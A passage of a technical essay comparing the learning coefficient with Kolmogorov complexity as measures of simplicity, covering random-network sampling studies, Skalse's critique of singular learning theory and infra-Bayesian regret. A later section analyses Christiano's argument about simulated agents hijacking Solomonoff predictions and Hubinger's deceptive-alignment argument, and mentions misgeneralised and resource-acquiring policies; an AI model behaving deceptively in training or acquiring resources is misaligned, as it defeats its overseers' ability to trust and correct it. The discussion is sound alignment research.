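Quantization would give the same ranking as the learning coefficient here. If f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 on average in squared error, then at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, specifying w takes about 13 bits near 1 and about 1.2 bits near 0. The lookup table is simpler by both measures, although its shortest program is much longer. The measures agree because both depend on how precisely w must be set within this model, which already contains the lookup table.

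Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived. They argue that the weights in a real network seem to work more like source code than like a dial that switches between two ready-made functions, so the LLC might depend less on the choice of model. The Pythia experiments don't test this, because they compare the LLC only with the precision of the weights.

Someone who has the training data and a program that exactly reproduces a Pythia training run needs only the step number to obtain any checkpoint up to step 90,000, and that number takes at most about 17 bits. Given the data and the program, the Kolmogorov complexity of a late checkpoint can exceed that of an early one by only a few bits plus a constant, even if the late checkpoint's weights require a much finer grid. Without the data, a late checkpoint may be more complex because it depends on more text, but the number of quantization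 levels doesn't measure that difference.

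## Experiments on which functions random networks favour

Urdshals and colleagues measured how coarsely they could round the weights of trained networks. Older experiments used untrained networks. Researchers draw all the weights of a small network at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. The fraction of draws that produce a given function estimates the fraction of weight space that computes it. Simple functions are by far the most common in these experiments, but the fraction of weight space that computes a function is a different quantity from the learning coefficient λ.

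### Counting the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them, then drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ weight settings from Gaussian or uniform distributions.

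A string of 128 bits describes each function by listing its outputs in the numerical order of the inputs. As a computable stand-in for K, the researchers used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm that splits a string into words and starts a new word whenever the current one has not occurred before. For a string x of n bits, the complexity is

log₂ n · [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2,

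where N is the number of words. The two constant strings get a complexity of log₂ n, which is 7 for 128 bits.

All the frequent functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has probability

1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸).

The most common function appeared in about 1.1% of random draws of the weights and the thousandth most common in about 0.001%, whereas a uniform choice among all functions would give each a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The distribution of the weights made little difference.

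If Zipf's law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolated, since 10¹⁰ draws can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰. By the same law, functions with probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ would account for about 78% of the draws. The direct evidence therefore covers the most common functions, which occupy roughly a fifth of the weight space.

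Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced Lempel–Ziv complexity with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function, or with measures of how often a small change in the input changes the output. They also found a strong correlation between probability and simplicity in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 images. They had to approximate the probabilities for that network because no labelling of so many images would turn up twice.

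### The coding-theorem argument

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a bound from algorithmic information theory. If a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b),

where K̃ is a computable approximation to K, and a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. For a network, the random inputs are the weights and the outputs are functions.

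A version with K itself follows from the link between probabilities and code lengths. Suppose a program contains a description of the network and of the distribution of its weights, rounded to finite precision. The program can compute the probability P(f) of every function and construct a prefix code in which f has a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. The description and the codeword together specify f, so

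K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(network) + constant.

Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(network) + constant). A complex function therefore can't have a high probability unless the network's description is long.

A simple function can still have a low probability under this bound. The codeword is only one way of describing f, and a much shorter program may exist. A procedure that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would satisfy the bound, even though the constant function would then be as improbable as any particular patternless one. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore say that the bound does not prove that a procedure is biased.

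Random samples nevertheless tend to lie near the bound. The weights 2^(−K(f)) add up to at most 1, so the functions with P(f) below 2^(−K(f) − s) have total probability at most 2^(−s). For s = 10, fewer than one draw in a thousand gives such a function. This holds for every procedure, including the unbiased one, where nearly all samples have K close to 128. A plot of sampled functions can therefore show a clear slope even when many simple functions lie far below the bound and are never sampled.

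The bound is also loose for small networks. A function of seven binary inputs has K of at most 128 bits plus a constant, and a program that describes the network and computes all the probabilities could easily be that long. The theory gets stronger as the number of inputs n grows, because a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to describe, while the description of the network grows much more slowly.

A reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out that the bound applies equally to simple polynomial models, which may generalise poorly. On this view, the open question is why neural networks neglect fewer useful simple functions than other models do. Joar Skalse, who wrote the essay and worked with Mingard and Louis on related experiments, accepts part of this, commenting (as logical lunatic) that he does not claim every function with low Kolmogorov complexity has a large volume.

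### Weakening the preference for simple functions

The 2018 experiments could not easily show that the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation, because changing the weight distribution barely changed the preference. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied this preference. They used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units and drew the weights from Gaussian distributions with widths σ_w from 1 to 8. A larger σ_w makes the network's behaviour chaotic and weakens its preference for simple functions.

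A slightly weaker bias towards simple functions matters because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, the network is about equally likely to compute a function of each complexity. With a = 0.8, the total probability at K = 120 is about a million times the total at K = 20.

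In 10⁸ draws, the distribution over complexities was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and heavily weighted towards complex functions at σ_w = 8. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But each still has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too low for 10⁸ draws to measure directly.

The researchers then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. For simple target functions, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. For very complex targets, both did badly.

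Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the probability of each complexity in random networks by the chance that the most accurate functions of that complexity would fit the training data. These predictions closely matched the trained networks, which suggests that random sampling reveals much of what training favours. However, they used a variant of gradient descent that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. In the 2018 study, ordinary stochastic gradient descent often failed to fit these Boolean functions.

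Mingard (2025) extends this work in a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reporting that Zipf's law holds across many architectures and data sets and proving that a Zipfian prior is necessary for efficient learning. The Solomonoff prior is also asymptotically Zipfian. But Zipf's law describes only how fast probabilities fall with rank, and would still hold if the simplest and most complex functions swapped probabilities. The case for a preference for simplicity therefore depends on the functions' measured complexities.

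### Total volume and the learning coefficient

These experiments estimate P(f), the share of all weight settings whose outputs, rounded to 0 or 1, equal f on every input. None of them measures λ. In the volume law V(ε) ~ cε^λ, P(f) resembles the constant c more than the exponent λ. If the error counts only wrong labels, the volume stops shrinking once it reaches P(f), so the exponent is zero for every function that has a positive volume. λ can differ between these functions only if the error also depends on the outputs before rounding.

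Lau and colleagues' mixture of a simple rule and a random lookup table shows how the two can agree or disagree. Its parameter w, between 0 and 1, gives the rule a weight of g(w) = w⁸ and the lookup table the rest. Suppose both functions output 0 or 1. After rounding, the model computes the rule if g(w) is above one half and the lookup table if it is below. The table compares w⁸ with

g(w) = (1 + c)w⁸ / (w⁸ + c), where c = 10⁻⁸,

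which rises much earlier but behaves like a multiple of w⁸ near zero.

| g(w) | λ of rule | λ of lookup table | Volume of rule | Volume of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w⁸ | 1/2 | 1/16 | 8% | 92% |
| (1 + c)w⁸ / (w⁸ + c) | 1/2 | 1/16 | 90% | 10% |

The lookup table has the lower λ for both choices of g. It also has the larger volume when g is w⁸, but the rule has the larger volume with the other choice.

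Total volume also includes every region of weight space that computes the function, while the local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a single point. Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the function, so a solution whose 40 units all do different things has 40! copies. These copies add about 159 bits to the logarithm of the volume but don't change the LLC.

Volume and λ tend to agree when functions differ mainly in how many weights they constrain. If a function requires each of k weights to lie within a given tenth of its range and leaves the others free, its volume is 10^(−k). If the error is quadratic in those k weights, λ is k/2, so a function that constrains fewer weights has both a larger volume and a lower λ. A commenter on Skalse's essay described a similar case, in which a network with four hidden units learns a function that needs only three, and the spare unit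 gives the solutions extra freedom.

Whether λ or volume matters more depends on the amount of data. With 64 training examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes λ log₂ n by only 6 bits, whereas a range of 39 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to about 130 bits. With a million examples, the same difference in λ changes the term by about 20 bits, and as the data grows, λ eventually dominates. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly warns that the approximations of singular learning theory can be very inaccurate at finite data in networks with many parameters.

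Valle Pérez and colleagues used total volume to bound errors on new data. The more likely random weights are to fit the whole training set, the lower their bound. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, the bound on expected error was 13.4%, and the measured error was 2.3%. On photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. The calculation assumes that training picks weights roughly uniformly from those that fit the data, and relies on approximations for wide networks.

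### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

In his November 2023 essay, Skalse argues that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. Its theorems apply to any model that meets their conditions, including models that favour complicated functions. An explanation must also show that the functions a network favours resemble those that occur in the world. Skalse thinks the random-sampling experiments show this, and that singular learning theory is then no longer needed to explain generalisation.

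Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. Each of the five coefficients is the product of a separate group of parameters, with one, two, three, four and five parameters in the groups. He claims that a complicated polynomial can have a lower λ than a simpler one that fits the data equally well, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

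However, counting these directions doesn't give λ. If the inputs are varied enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, for the same reason that the earlier error w₁²w₂² has a λ of 1/2. Every polynomial in the interior of the model therefore has a λ of 5/2, and only the multiplicity differs.

The example works with a small change, in which the coefficients of 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ are w₁⁹, w₂⁷, w₃⁵, w₄³ and w₅, with each parameter between −2 and 2. A coefficient of zero now contributes 1/18, 1/14, 1/10, 1/6 or 1/2 to λ, respectively, and a nonzero coefficient always contributes 1/2. λ is about 1.29 for x² and about 0.89 for x⁴, so the model does favour the higher power. Skalse's general point therefore holds, although his original example does not establish it.

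Murfet agreed with much of the criticism. He thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Both also accepted that the theory usefully links a network's expected error to λ, even though it does not explain why λ should be low for natural data.

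Murfet objected mainly to the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity. The LLC measures only how much information is needed to refine parameters that are already nearly right, and in some models a complicated function can need less than a simple one. A mismatch between the LLC and Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't mean the theory is wrong.

Another commenter called Kolmogorov complexity "a misleading path". Skalse conceded he had used the term loosely, and said that a network's preferences are only mostly correlated with K on typical problems. He also called his polynomial model pathological and thought low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in actual neural networks. The sampling data can't confirm this, because they contain no estimates of λ.

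Two other replies questioned how much the approaches differ. Vaintrob argued that Skalse's account comes close to the definition of λ, since both concern the bits needed to specify suitable weights. Both counts are in bits, but the lookup-table example shows that they can rank functions in opposite orders. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that Skalse's approach could count as part of singular learning theory in a broad sense, and that researchers could investigate whether it gives upper or lower bounds on λ.

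### Small circuits and short formulas

Skalse expected fully connected networks to favour functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, or something very close to it, but he did not claim to be sure and proposed testing this. The 2018 experiments can't determine which kind of simplicity networks favour, because the complexity measures they compared are correlated with one another and the most common functions are simple by all of them.

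Mingard's thesis offers a partial test by introducing a fully connected network with discrete weights. It proves that the network corresponds exactly to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join AND conditions with OR, as in "(A and not B) or C". In random networks of this kind, the probability of a function falls exponentially as its shortest DNF formula gets longer. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, strengthens this preference for functions with short formulas and improves generalisation.

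A DNF formula is a very shallow Boolean circuit, and a function's shortest DNF formula can be much longer than its smallest circuit. Parity on seven inputs needs only six two-input gates if exclusive-or gates are allowed, but its shortest DNF formula needs 64 AND conditions, one for every input with an odd number of 1s. Mingard finds that these networks cannot learn functions without short formulas, and he treats parity as a special case that generalises badly. A short loop also computes parity, so for this kind of network formula length is a better guide than either unrestricted circuit size or program length.

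Ordinary networks with continuous weights could behave differently. Random sampling is a poor way to find out, because a function that never appears in 10¹⁰ draws could have a probability of 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻³⁸. Researchers could test this more directly by constructing or training networks that compute parity and estimating the volume of weights around each one. This would give a lower bound on parity's total volume, which they could compare with the volumes of functions that have equally small circuits but much shorter formulas.

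## What Solomonoff-style and infra-Bayesian arguments need from a complexity measure

Some arguments about AI alignment rely on the Solomonoff prior's preference for short programs. The learning coefficient λ can replace Kolmogorov complexity K in such an argument only if it also supports the step that depends on program length. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have made arguments in which this step is easy to find.

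### Programs that contain agents

Christiano argued in a 2016 essay that agents in simulated universes might control what the Solomonoff prior predicts. Imagine that people use the prior to predict a camera's readings and base important decisions on the predictions. The argument has four steps:

1. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws and output whatever happens at a certain place in it.
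2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes. The agents there work out that someone may be using the Solomonoff prior, and they make the output at that place match the camera's readings.
3. The intended program also has to describe a universe, and it then has to locate the camera and specify how physical events become readings. The agents' program needs only the laws of a universe and a place that is easy to specify, so it may be shorter.
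4. The agents' program then has most of the posterior probability, and the agents can change the output when a wrong prediction would benefit them.

Program length matters in going from the third step to the fourth. As long as both programs predict the readings equally well, the posterior odds in favour of the agents' program are

2^(K(intended) − K(agents)),

where the two terms are the lengths of the programs. A difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one, and more readings don't change them. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't rule this out. With a 20-bit lead, the agents' program can give one true reading a probability of only one in a million and still be about as probable as the intended program afterwards. In a high-stakes decision, one such error could be enough.

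The argument applies to a neural network only if the network can run the agents' program. A network with a limited number of steps can't simulate billions of years of physics. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* points out that a function with a small program may have no small circuit. Limits on computation therefore exclude most of the programs Christiano had in mind, whether we rank the rest by K or λ. A program that contains agents without simulating their whole history might still fit.

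If a model does contain both programs, the free energy formula gives posterior odds proportional to

n^(λ(intended) − λ(agents)).

These odds change with the amount of data, even if both programs predict perfectly. If the agents' program has a coefficient lower by 1/2, the factor in its favor is a thousand at a million data points and a million at 10¹². But a shorter program need not have the lower coefficient. In noisy Turing machines, program length gives only an upper bound on λ, and a longer program can have the lower λ because it corrects errors. So when λ replaces K, being shorter no longer implies being more probable, although the argument's conclusion could still be true for another reason.

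λ also leaves out a penalty for long simulations. Suppose a noisy Turing machine uses one entry of its table g times, and any misreading spoils the output. With a misreading probability of r, the output is wrong with a probability of about gr, so r must be g times smaller than if the machine used the entry once. The entry still adds 1/2 to λ, but specifying it takes log₂ g more bits. For 10³⁰ uses, that is about 100 bits per entry. A simulated civilisation might instead notice and correct the effects of a single misreading, which would reduce the penalty and could also lower λ. Neither the definition of λ nor the length of the program settles which effect is larger.

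### Simplicity and deceptive alignment

In a 2022 talk, Hubinger used simplicity to judge how likely training is to produce deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers did not intend, and it behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves that goal. Hubinger compares it with two kinds of aligned model that behave equally well in training. All of them contain a model of the world and a procedure for planning, and they differ in what else they need:

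- An internally aligned model contains a full description of the intended goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model contains a pointer to the part of its world model that describes what its developers want.
- A deceptively aligned model contains some other long-term goal.

The intended goal may take many bits to describe, and so may an accurate pointer, but a deceptive model can have whichever suitable goal is simplest. Hubinger therefore concludes that a bias towards simplicity favours deception. He also considers a bias towards fast computation, which works against deception because a deceptive model has to work out how to behave.

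Suppose the intended goal takes 100 bits, while a deceptive model needs 60 bits for its reasoning about training and 20 for its goal. The deceptive model is then 20 bits shorter and about a million times as probable. If its simplest suitable goal took 50 bits instead, it would be 10 bits longer than the internally aligned model, which would be about a thousand times as probable.

The length of the deceptive goal matters much less under λ. If many long-term goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the weights that store the goal can vary without raising the training loss, so they contribute nothing to λ. The weights that store an internally aligned model's goal can contribute 1/2 each if the training data constrain them. If the aligned model has 100 such weights and the deceptive model has 60 for reasoning about training, the deceptive model's coefficient is lower by 20. At a million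 data points, this favours the deceptive model by about 400 bits, even if every suitable deceptive goal is complicated.

Adding up the Solomonoff weights of all deceptive programs, instead of taking only the shortest, makes a similar adjustment. If any goal counts, the bits that specify the goal don't reduce the total weight, which is 2⁻⁶⁰ instead of the shortest program's 2⁻⁸⁰. So the contrast is partly between a single program and a class of programs. Even with the summed weights, the preference under the Solomonoff prior stays fixed as n grows, while a preference based on λ gets stronger.

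This comparison depends on how freely the goal can vary. If only one in a thousand settings of the goal weights leads to good behaviour in training, the deceptive model takes about 10 more bits to specify, but λ doesn't change as long as the goal weights can still vary a little. Nobody has measured either quantity for a deceptive network and an aligned one with the same training behaviour.

Under these assumptions, more data of the same kind would make the problem worse. Both models fit the training data, so their losses cancel and only the λ log n terms differ, by an amount that grows with n. Data on which the deceptive model behaves differently would change this, because the difference in loss would then grow in proportion to n. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the general worry that a model could do well on its training loss and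 act unsafely in another setting. An LLC estimate made on the training loss has the same limitation, since a low value could reflect a simple aligned model or a deceptive one with many interchangeable goals.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Solomonoff's theory and λ both work best when the truth is realizable. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it addresses reinforcement learning without assuming realizability. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards from an environment. Diffractor and Vanessa also call non-realizability "prior misspecification" in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

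Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a computational reason why the problem is hard to avoid. An agent can usually work only with hypotheses that it can simulate, and the real environment may be too complex to simulate. The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents, because if Alice tries to simulate Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends.

A source of bits shows what can go wrong. Every second bit is 0, and the others come from a process too complex for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses:

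- A: every second bit is 0, and each of the others is 1 with probability 0.9.
- B: all the bits are fair coin tosses.

If the complex process happens to produce only 0s, each pair of bits has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.25 under B. After 20 pairs, B is about 90 million times as probable as A. The agent now treats every second bit as a coin toss, although A was right about those bits from the start.

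An infra-Bayesian agent can replace A with H, the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0, with no constraint on the other bits. Suppose the agent may bet on each bit, winning one unit if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. It judges a policy by the lowest expected winnings over the distributions in H. Betting on 0 at every second bit wins one unit each time. A fixed bet on any other bit has a worst case of −1, so the agent does better not to bet on those bits. This policy guarantees one unit per pair of bits, whatever the complex process does.

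Infra-Bayesian regret measures how far a policy π falls short of the best guarantee:

Reg(π, H) = max_π′ min_(μ∈H) E[winnings of π′] − min_(μ∈H) E[winnings of π],

where μ is the distribution that generates the bits. An agent learns a collection of such sets if, for each set, its regret per round tends to zero. The truth has to belong to a set in the collection, but the agent never needs an exact model of it. The full theory uses somewhat more general objects than sets, called infradistributions, which let the agent update its beliefs without contradicting its earlier plans.

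Vinayak Pathak describes a different way to use a set of distributions. The set contains priors over environments, and the agent minimises its largest expected regret across these priors. This regret is the usual worst-case regret if the set contains every prior, and ordinary Bayesian regret if it contains only one.

No regret bound is possible if a first mistake can be permanent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two environments where the same two actions lead to permanent states with opposite rewards. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't try both actions. Kosoy calls such situations traps, and most regret bounds assume there are none.

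### A simplicity prior over sets

Program length enters when the agent has many such sets to choose from. In the example, let each set correspond to a rule r that predicts every second bit and leaves the others open. Give each rule a weight of 2^(−K(r)), and let the agent bet with the weighted majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but the true rule's weight always remains. The agent therefore makes at most K(r) wrong bets. Each leaves it two units below the best guarantee, so its regret is at most

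2K(r).

An 11-bit rule limits the regret to 22 units, however long the betting lasts. The agent ignores the unpredictable bits, so their complexity doesn't affect the bound.

No agent can compute K, so Kosoy wants a more practical prior. Her agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which combines the Solomonoff prior with maximising expected reward. It then asks for a "frugal universal prior", or an infra-Bayesian version of one, with these properties:

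- It gives higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It includes hypotheses sophisticated enough for the real world.
- An agent can find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time, such as a polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis and the agent's history.
- If there are no traps, a practical learning algorithm has a good regret bound.

Limiting the running time of Solomonoff's programs typically gives an agent that is computable but still impractical. Priors that allow fast learning usually don't favor simplicity. Kosoy therefore looks for new description languages. One describes environments as combinations of parts that don't interact and processes on different time scales, and an agent can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. The length of a description in such a language would replace K.

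Manifund's *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA* describes a project that follows this approach. The aim is to find a more informative measure than K, which is uncomputable and doesn't properly order nearby hypotheses. Researchers can estimate λ, but they would have to justify a choice of parameters before using it for this purpose, because the order it gives hypotheses depends on the parameterization.

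Another difficulty is deciding what the description should cover. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis as a rule for the agent's own observations. Kosoy objects that physics looks simple in terms of particles or fields but would be extremely complicated as a rule for the colours on a person's retina. The extra description needed to get from physics to observations also lengthens the intended program in Christiano's argument. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is an attempt to remove this dependence on the agent's point of view. Using λ wouldn't remove it, because λ is also defined using the error in predicting observations.

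Kosoy's agenda mentions singular learning theory once, as an interesting approach to the theory of deep learning. She thinks transformers may already be learning with something like the frugal universal prior, so a theory of their inductive biases could help identify that prior. She gives this work low priority because many academics pursue it and a breakthrough could speed up AI capabilities. The agenda doesn't compare λ with the simplicity prior it calls for, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison for infra-Bayesian hypotheses, so the comparison below relies on the definitions.

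### Testing λ against the requirements

The table compares K and λ on six properties that these arguments use, though no single argument uses all of them.

| Requirement | K with the Solomonoff prior | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight fixed before any data | yes, for a chosen machine | no |
| Finite total excess error | yes, if the truth is computable | no, it grows like λ log n |
| Same value for every input distribution | yes | no |
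| Valid without independent data | yes | not in Watanabe's theorems |
| Valid if no hypothesis is exactly true | partly | partly |
| Applies to sets of distributions | yes, if a program describes the set | no standard definition |

The first and most basic requirement is that the learner can set prior weights before it knows the true distribution, but λ depends on that distribution. Pathak raises this dependence as a possible weakness of singular learning theory in general, arguing that a theory of generalisation should not require knowledge of the distribution the learner is trying to discover.

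Using 2^(−λ) as a weight would also fail because infinitely many hypotheses can have the same λ, as in the coin model, and their weights would add up to infinity. The prior over parameters does provide fixed weights, and Bushnaq's bound uses these in place of 2^(−K).

A finite total matters in arguments that limit how many serious mistakes a learner can ever make, and λ log n grows without limit. Regret bounds usually only require the total to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, which λ log n does.

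Dependence on the input distribution is a larger problem for Hubinger's argument, which concerns what a model does after training. λ covers a model's behaviour only on inputs that occur in the data, whereas program length covers its behaviour on every input. Using λ to argue about behaviour on other inputs therefore requires a further assumption. Pathak asked whether any theorem uses singular learning theory to quantify performance on a new distribution, and said the papers he had read dealt only with the original one. Bushnaq's bound avoids this problem and doesn't need independent data either.

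Infra-Bayesian arguments particularly need results that don't assume independent data, because the environment may react to the agent's earlier actions. For example, an opponent in a game can change its strategy after seeing the agent's moves. An error bound for a mixture still holds in such cases if it applies to every sequence, but the asymptotic formula with λ needs a new proof.

Neither measure fully handles a truth outside the hypothesis class. For λ, the free energy formula can hold relative to the best parameter if Watanabe's condition on the variance is met. For the Solomonoff prior, Kosoy cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a deterministic computable part of a sequence even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. In the earlier example, such a learner would eventually predict every second bit correctly without infra-Bayesian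 hypotheses. Extending the result to random parts, or to reinforcement learning, is an open problem.

λ has a different weakness on the last requirement. K applies directly to a set such as H, because a program can describe the set in a few lines. To define λ for sets, one could let each parameter w specify a set and measure the KL divergence from the truth to the set's nearest member. If the true coin is fair and each w from 0 to 1 specifies the set of coins with biases within 0.1 of w, then every w from 0.4 to 0.6 has zero error. The volume of good parameters approaches 0.2 as ε shrinks, so λ is 0.

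Making the sets larger would keep λ at 0 and increase the volume. The set of all coins makes no prediction, yet it would have no error and fill the whole parameter space. This definition would therefore favour uninformative hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian regret avoids this because it also depends on how much reward a hypothesis lets the agent guarantee. A useful version of λ for sets would have to depend on rewards too.

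### The learning coefficient of the regret function

The nearest existing result does include rewards, but for a single environment. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the error of a statistical model with the regret of a policy. For weights w, the regret is

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the expected total reward and R_max is the highest value any weights can achieve. The LLC of G describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal policies shrinks as the allowed regret goes to zero.

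They also need a substitute for the Bayesian posterior, since a reward is not a probability. They define a generalised posterior, proportional to

exp(−n G_n(w)) φ(w),

where φ is the prior and G_n is an estimate of the regret from n trajectories. A trajectory is a record of one complete attempt at the task. Earlier policies may have produced the trajectories, so each trajectory's regret is multiplied by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The unknown probabilities of the environment cancel in this ratio.

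Their Theorem 4.3 gives the same kind of free energy formula as Watanabe's,

F_n = n G_n(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms,

for a small region around a suitable minimum w₀. A simpler policy with more regret can therefore have a higher posterior probability than a better but more complex one until n is large enough. The balance changes at roughly the n for which

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

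If the coefficients differ by 200 and the regrets by 0.05, this happens at about 43,000 trajectories.

The theorem assumes that no trajectory does better than the best expected reward from its starting state. This holds if the model contains an optimal policy and each action has a fixed result. Random rewards can violate the assumption. If a coin toss gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the expected reward is 0.5, so a trajectory that gets heads has a regret of −0.5. Elliott and colleagues think that going much beyond their assumption will require new techniques. For minima that are not globally optimal, they also need a condition on the variance.

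They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that searches for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The network passed through up to three stable stages during training. In 25 runs with the same settings, the average LLC estimates were:

| Behaviour | Average estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
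| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Heads directly for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply as the LLC estimate rose between stages, as the researchers had expected from the theory. Within the last stage, the estimate gradually fell although the behaviour hardly changed. This suggests that the network was finding a more degenerate way to represent the same policy. A measure defined only on the policy would not reflect this change.

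The evidence comes from only one simple environment, and nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the generalised posterior. The estimates also share the problems of LLC sampling in language models, so their ranking is more informative than their size. The theorem assumes that the trajectories are independent, but in training each new policy depends on earlier trajectories.

Elliott and colleagues apply the formula to alignment. Safety arguments that assume training gets close enough to an optimal policy may fail if, with the data available, a simpler, misaligned policy has a higher posterior probability. Their main example is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal outside training. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would still have headed for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They also suggest that a policy of acquiring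 resources might be simpler to represent than many separate strategies for different tasks, and so might have a higher posterior probability despite its higher regret.

Their example also shows how much the learned policy can depend on the training distribution. If the cheese is always in the corner, heading for the corner is optimal. If the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, even very rarely, that policy has positive regret, but training may barely favor a different policy when few episodes place the cheese elsewhere.

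### Extending the result to infra-Bayesian agents

An infra-Bayesian version would first have to deal with worst cases, which can create corners in the regret function. Suppose an agent must bet on a single bit and bets on 0 with probability p. Its hypothesis contains two environments, one where the bit is 0 and one where it is 1. The worst-case expected winnings are −|2p − 1|, so the best choice is p = 1/2 and the regret is

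|2p − 1|.

The share of policies with regret at most ε is ε, so the exponent is 1. This example still follows a volume law, but the proof by Elliott and colleagues does not cover it, because the regret is not an analytic function of p.

The difficulty disappears for the regret that Pathak describes if the worst case is over k environments and a single policy in the model is optimal in all of them. The regret in each environment is then never negative, so the largest regret lies between the average and k times the average. Constant factors don't affect λ, so the worst-case regret has the same λ as the average regret, which is analytic if each environment's regret is. This argument doesn't apply to the betting example, because no policy is optimal in both environments.

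Another gap is that an infra-Bayesian agent also has to evaluate policies in environments that did not generate its data. The environment's probabilities cancel in the estimate G_n because the old and new policies act in the same environment. For other environments, the agent's hypotheses must supply the probabilities, and the agent must update those hypotheses as observations arrive. Elliott and colleagues use a posterior over policies and no prior over environments, whereas Kosoy's simplicity prior is over hypotheses about the world. A combined theory would need a rule for how beliefs about the world affect the posterior over policies.

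The theorem also describes where a posterior concentrates after n trajectories, but not how much reward the agent loses while collecting them. Kosoy uses a password game to show how large this loss can be. An agent types binary digits into a terminal and gets a reward only after entering the right password, and a mistake sends it back to the start. A 40-digit password has a K of about 40 bits plus a constant, and moving between any two states takes only about 40 steps. But finding the password by trial and error takes about 550 billion attempts on average, so K and the number of steps can't give the kind of regret bound one might hope for.

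λ has the same limitation. If the policy has one parameter for each digit, equal to the probability of getting that digit wrong, the regret near the solution is approximately the sum of the 40 parameters. The volume of nearly optimal policies is proportional to ε⁴⁰, so λ is 40. This describes how precisely the agent must set its policy once it knows the password. It doesn't include the search.

Regret bounds often use measures of a whole class of hypotheses rather than of individual ones. Pathak gives an example of why the complexity of individual hypotheses can mislead. Suppose a learner has to decide whether a rule labels each graph with the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or with the size of its largest group that has no connections between its points. Both sizes are hard to compute in general. But if every pair of points in a graph is connected,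 the first size is the number of points and the second is 1, so the learner can identify the rule by asking for the label of that one graph.

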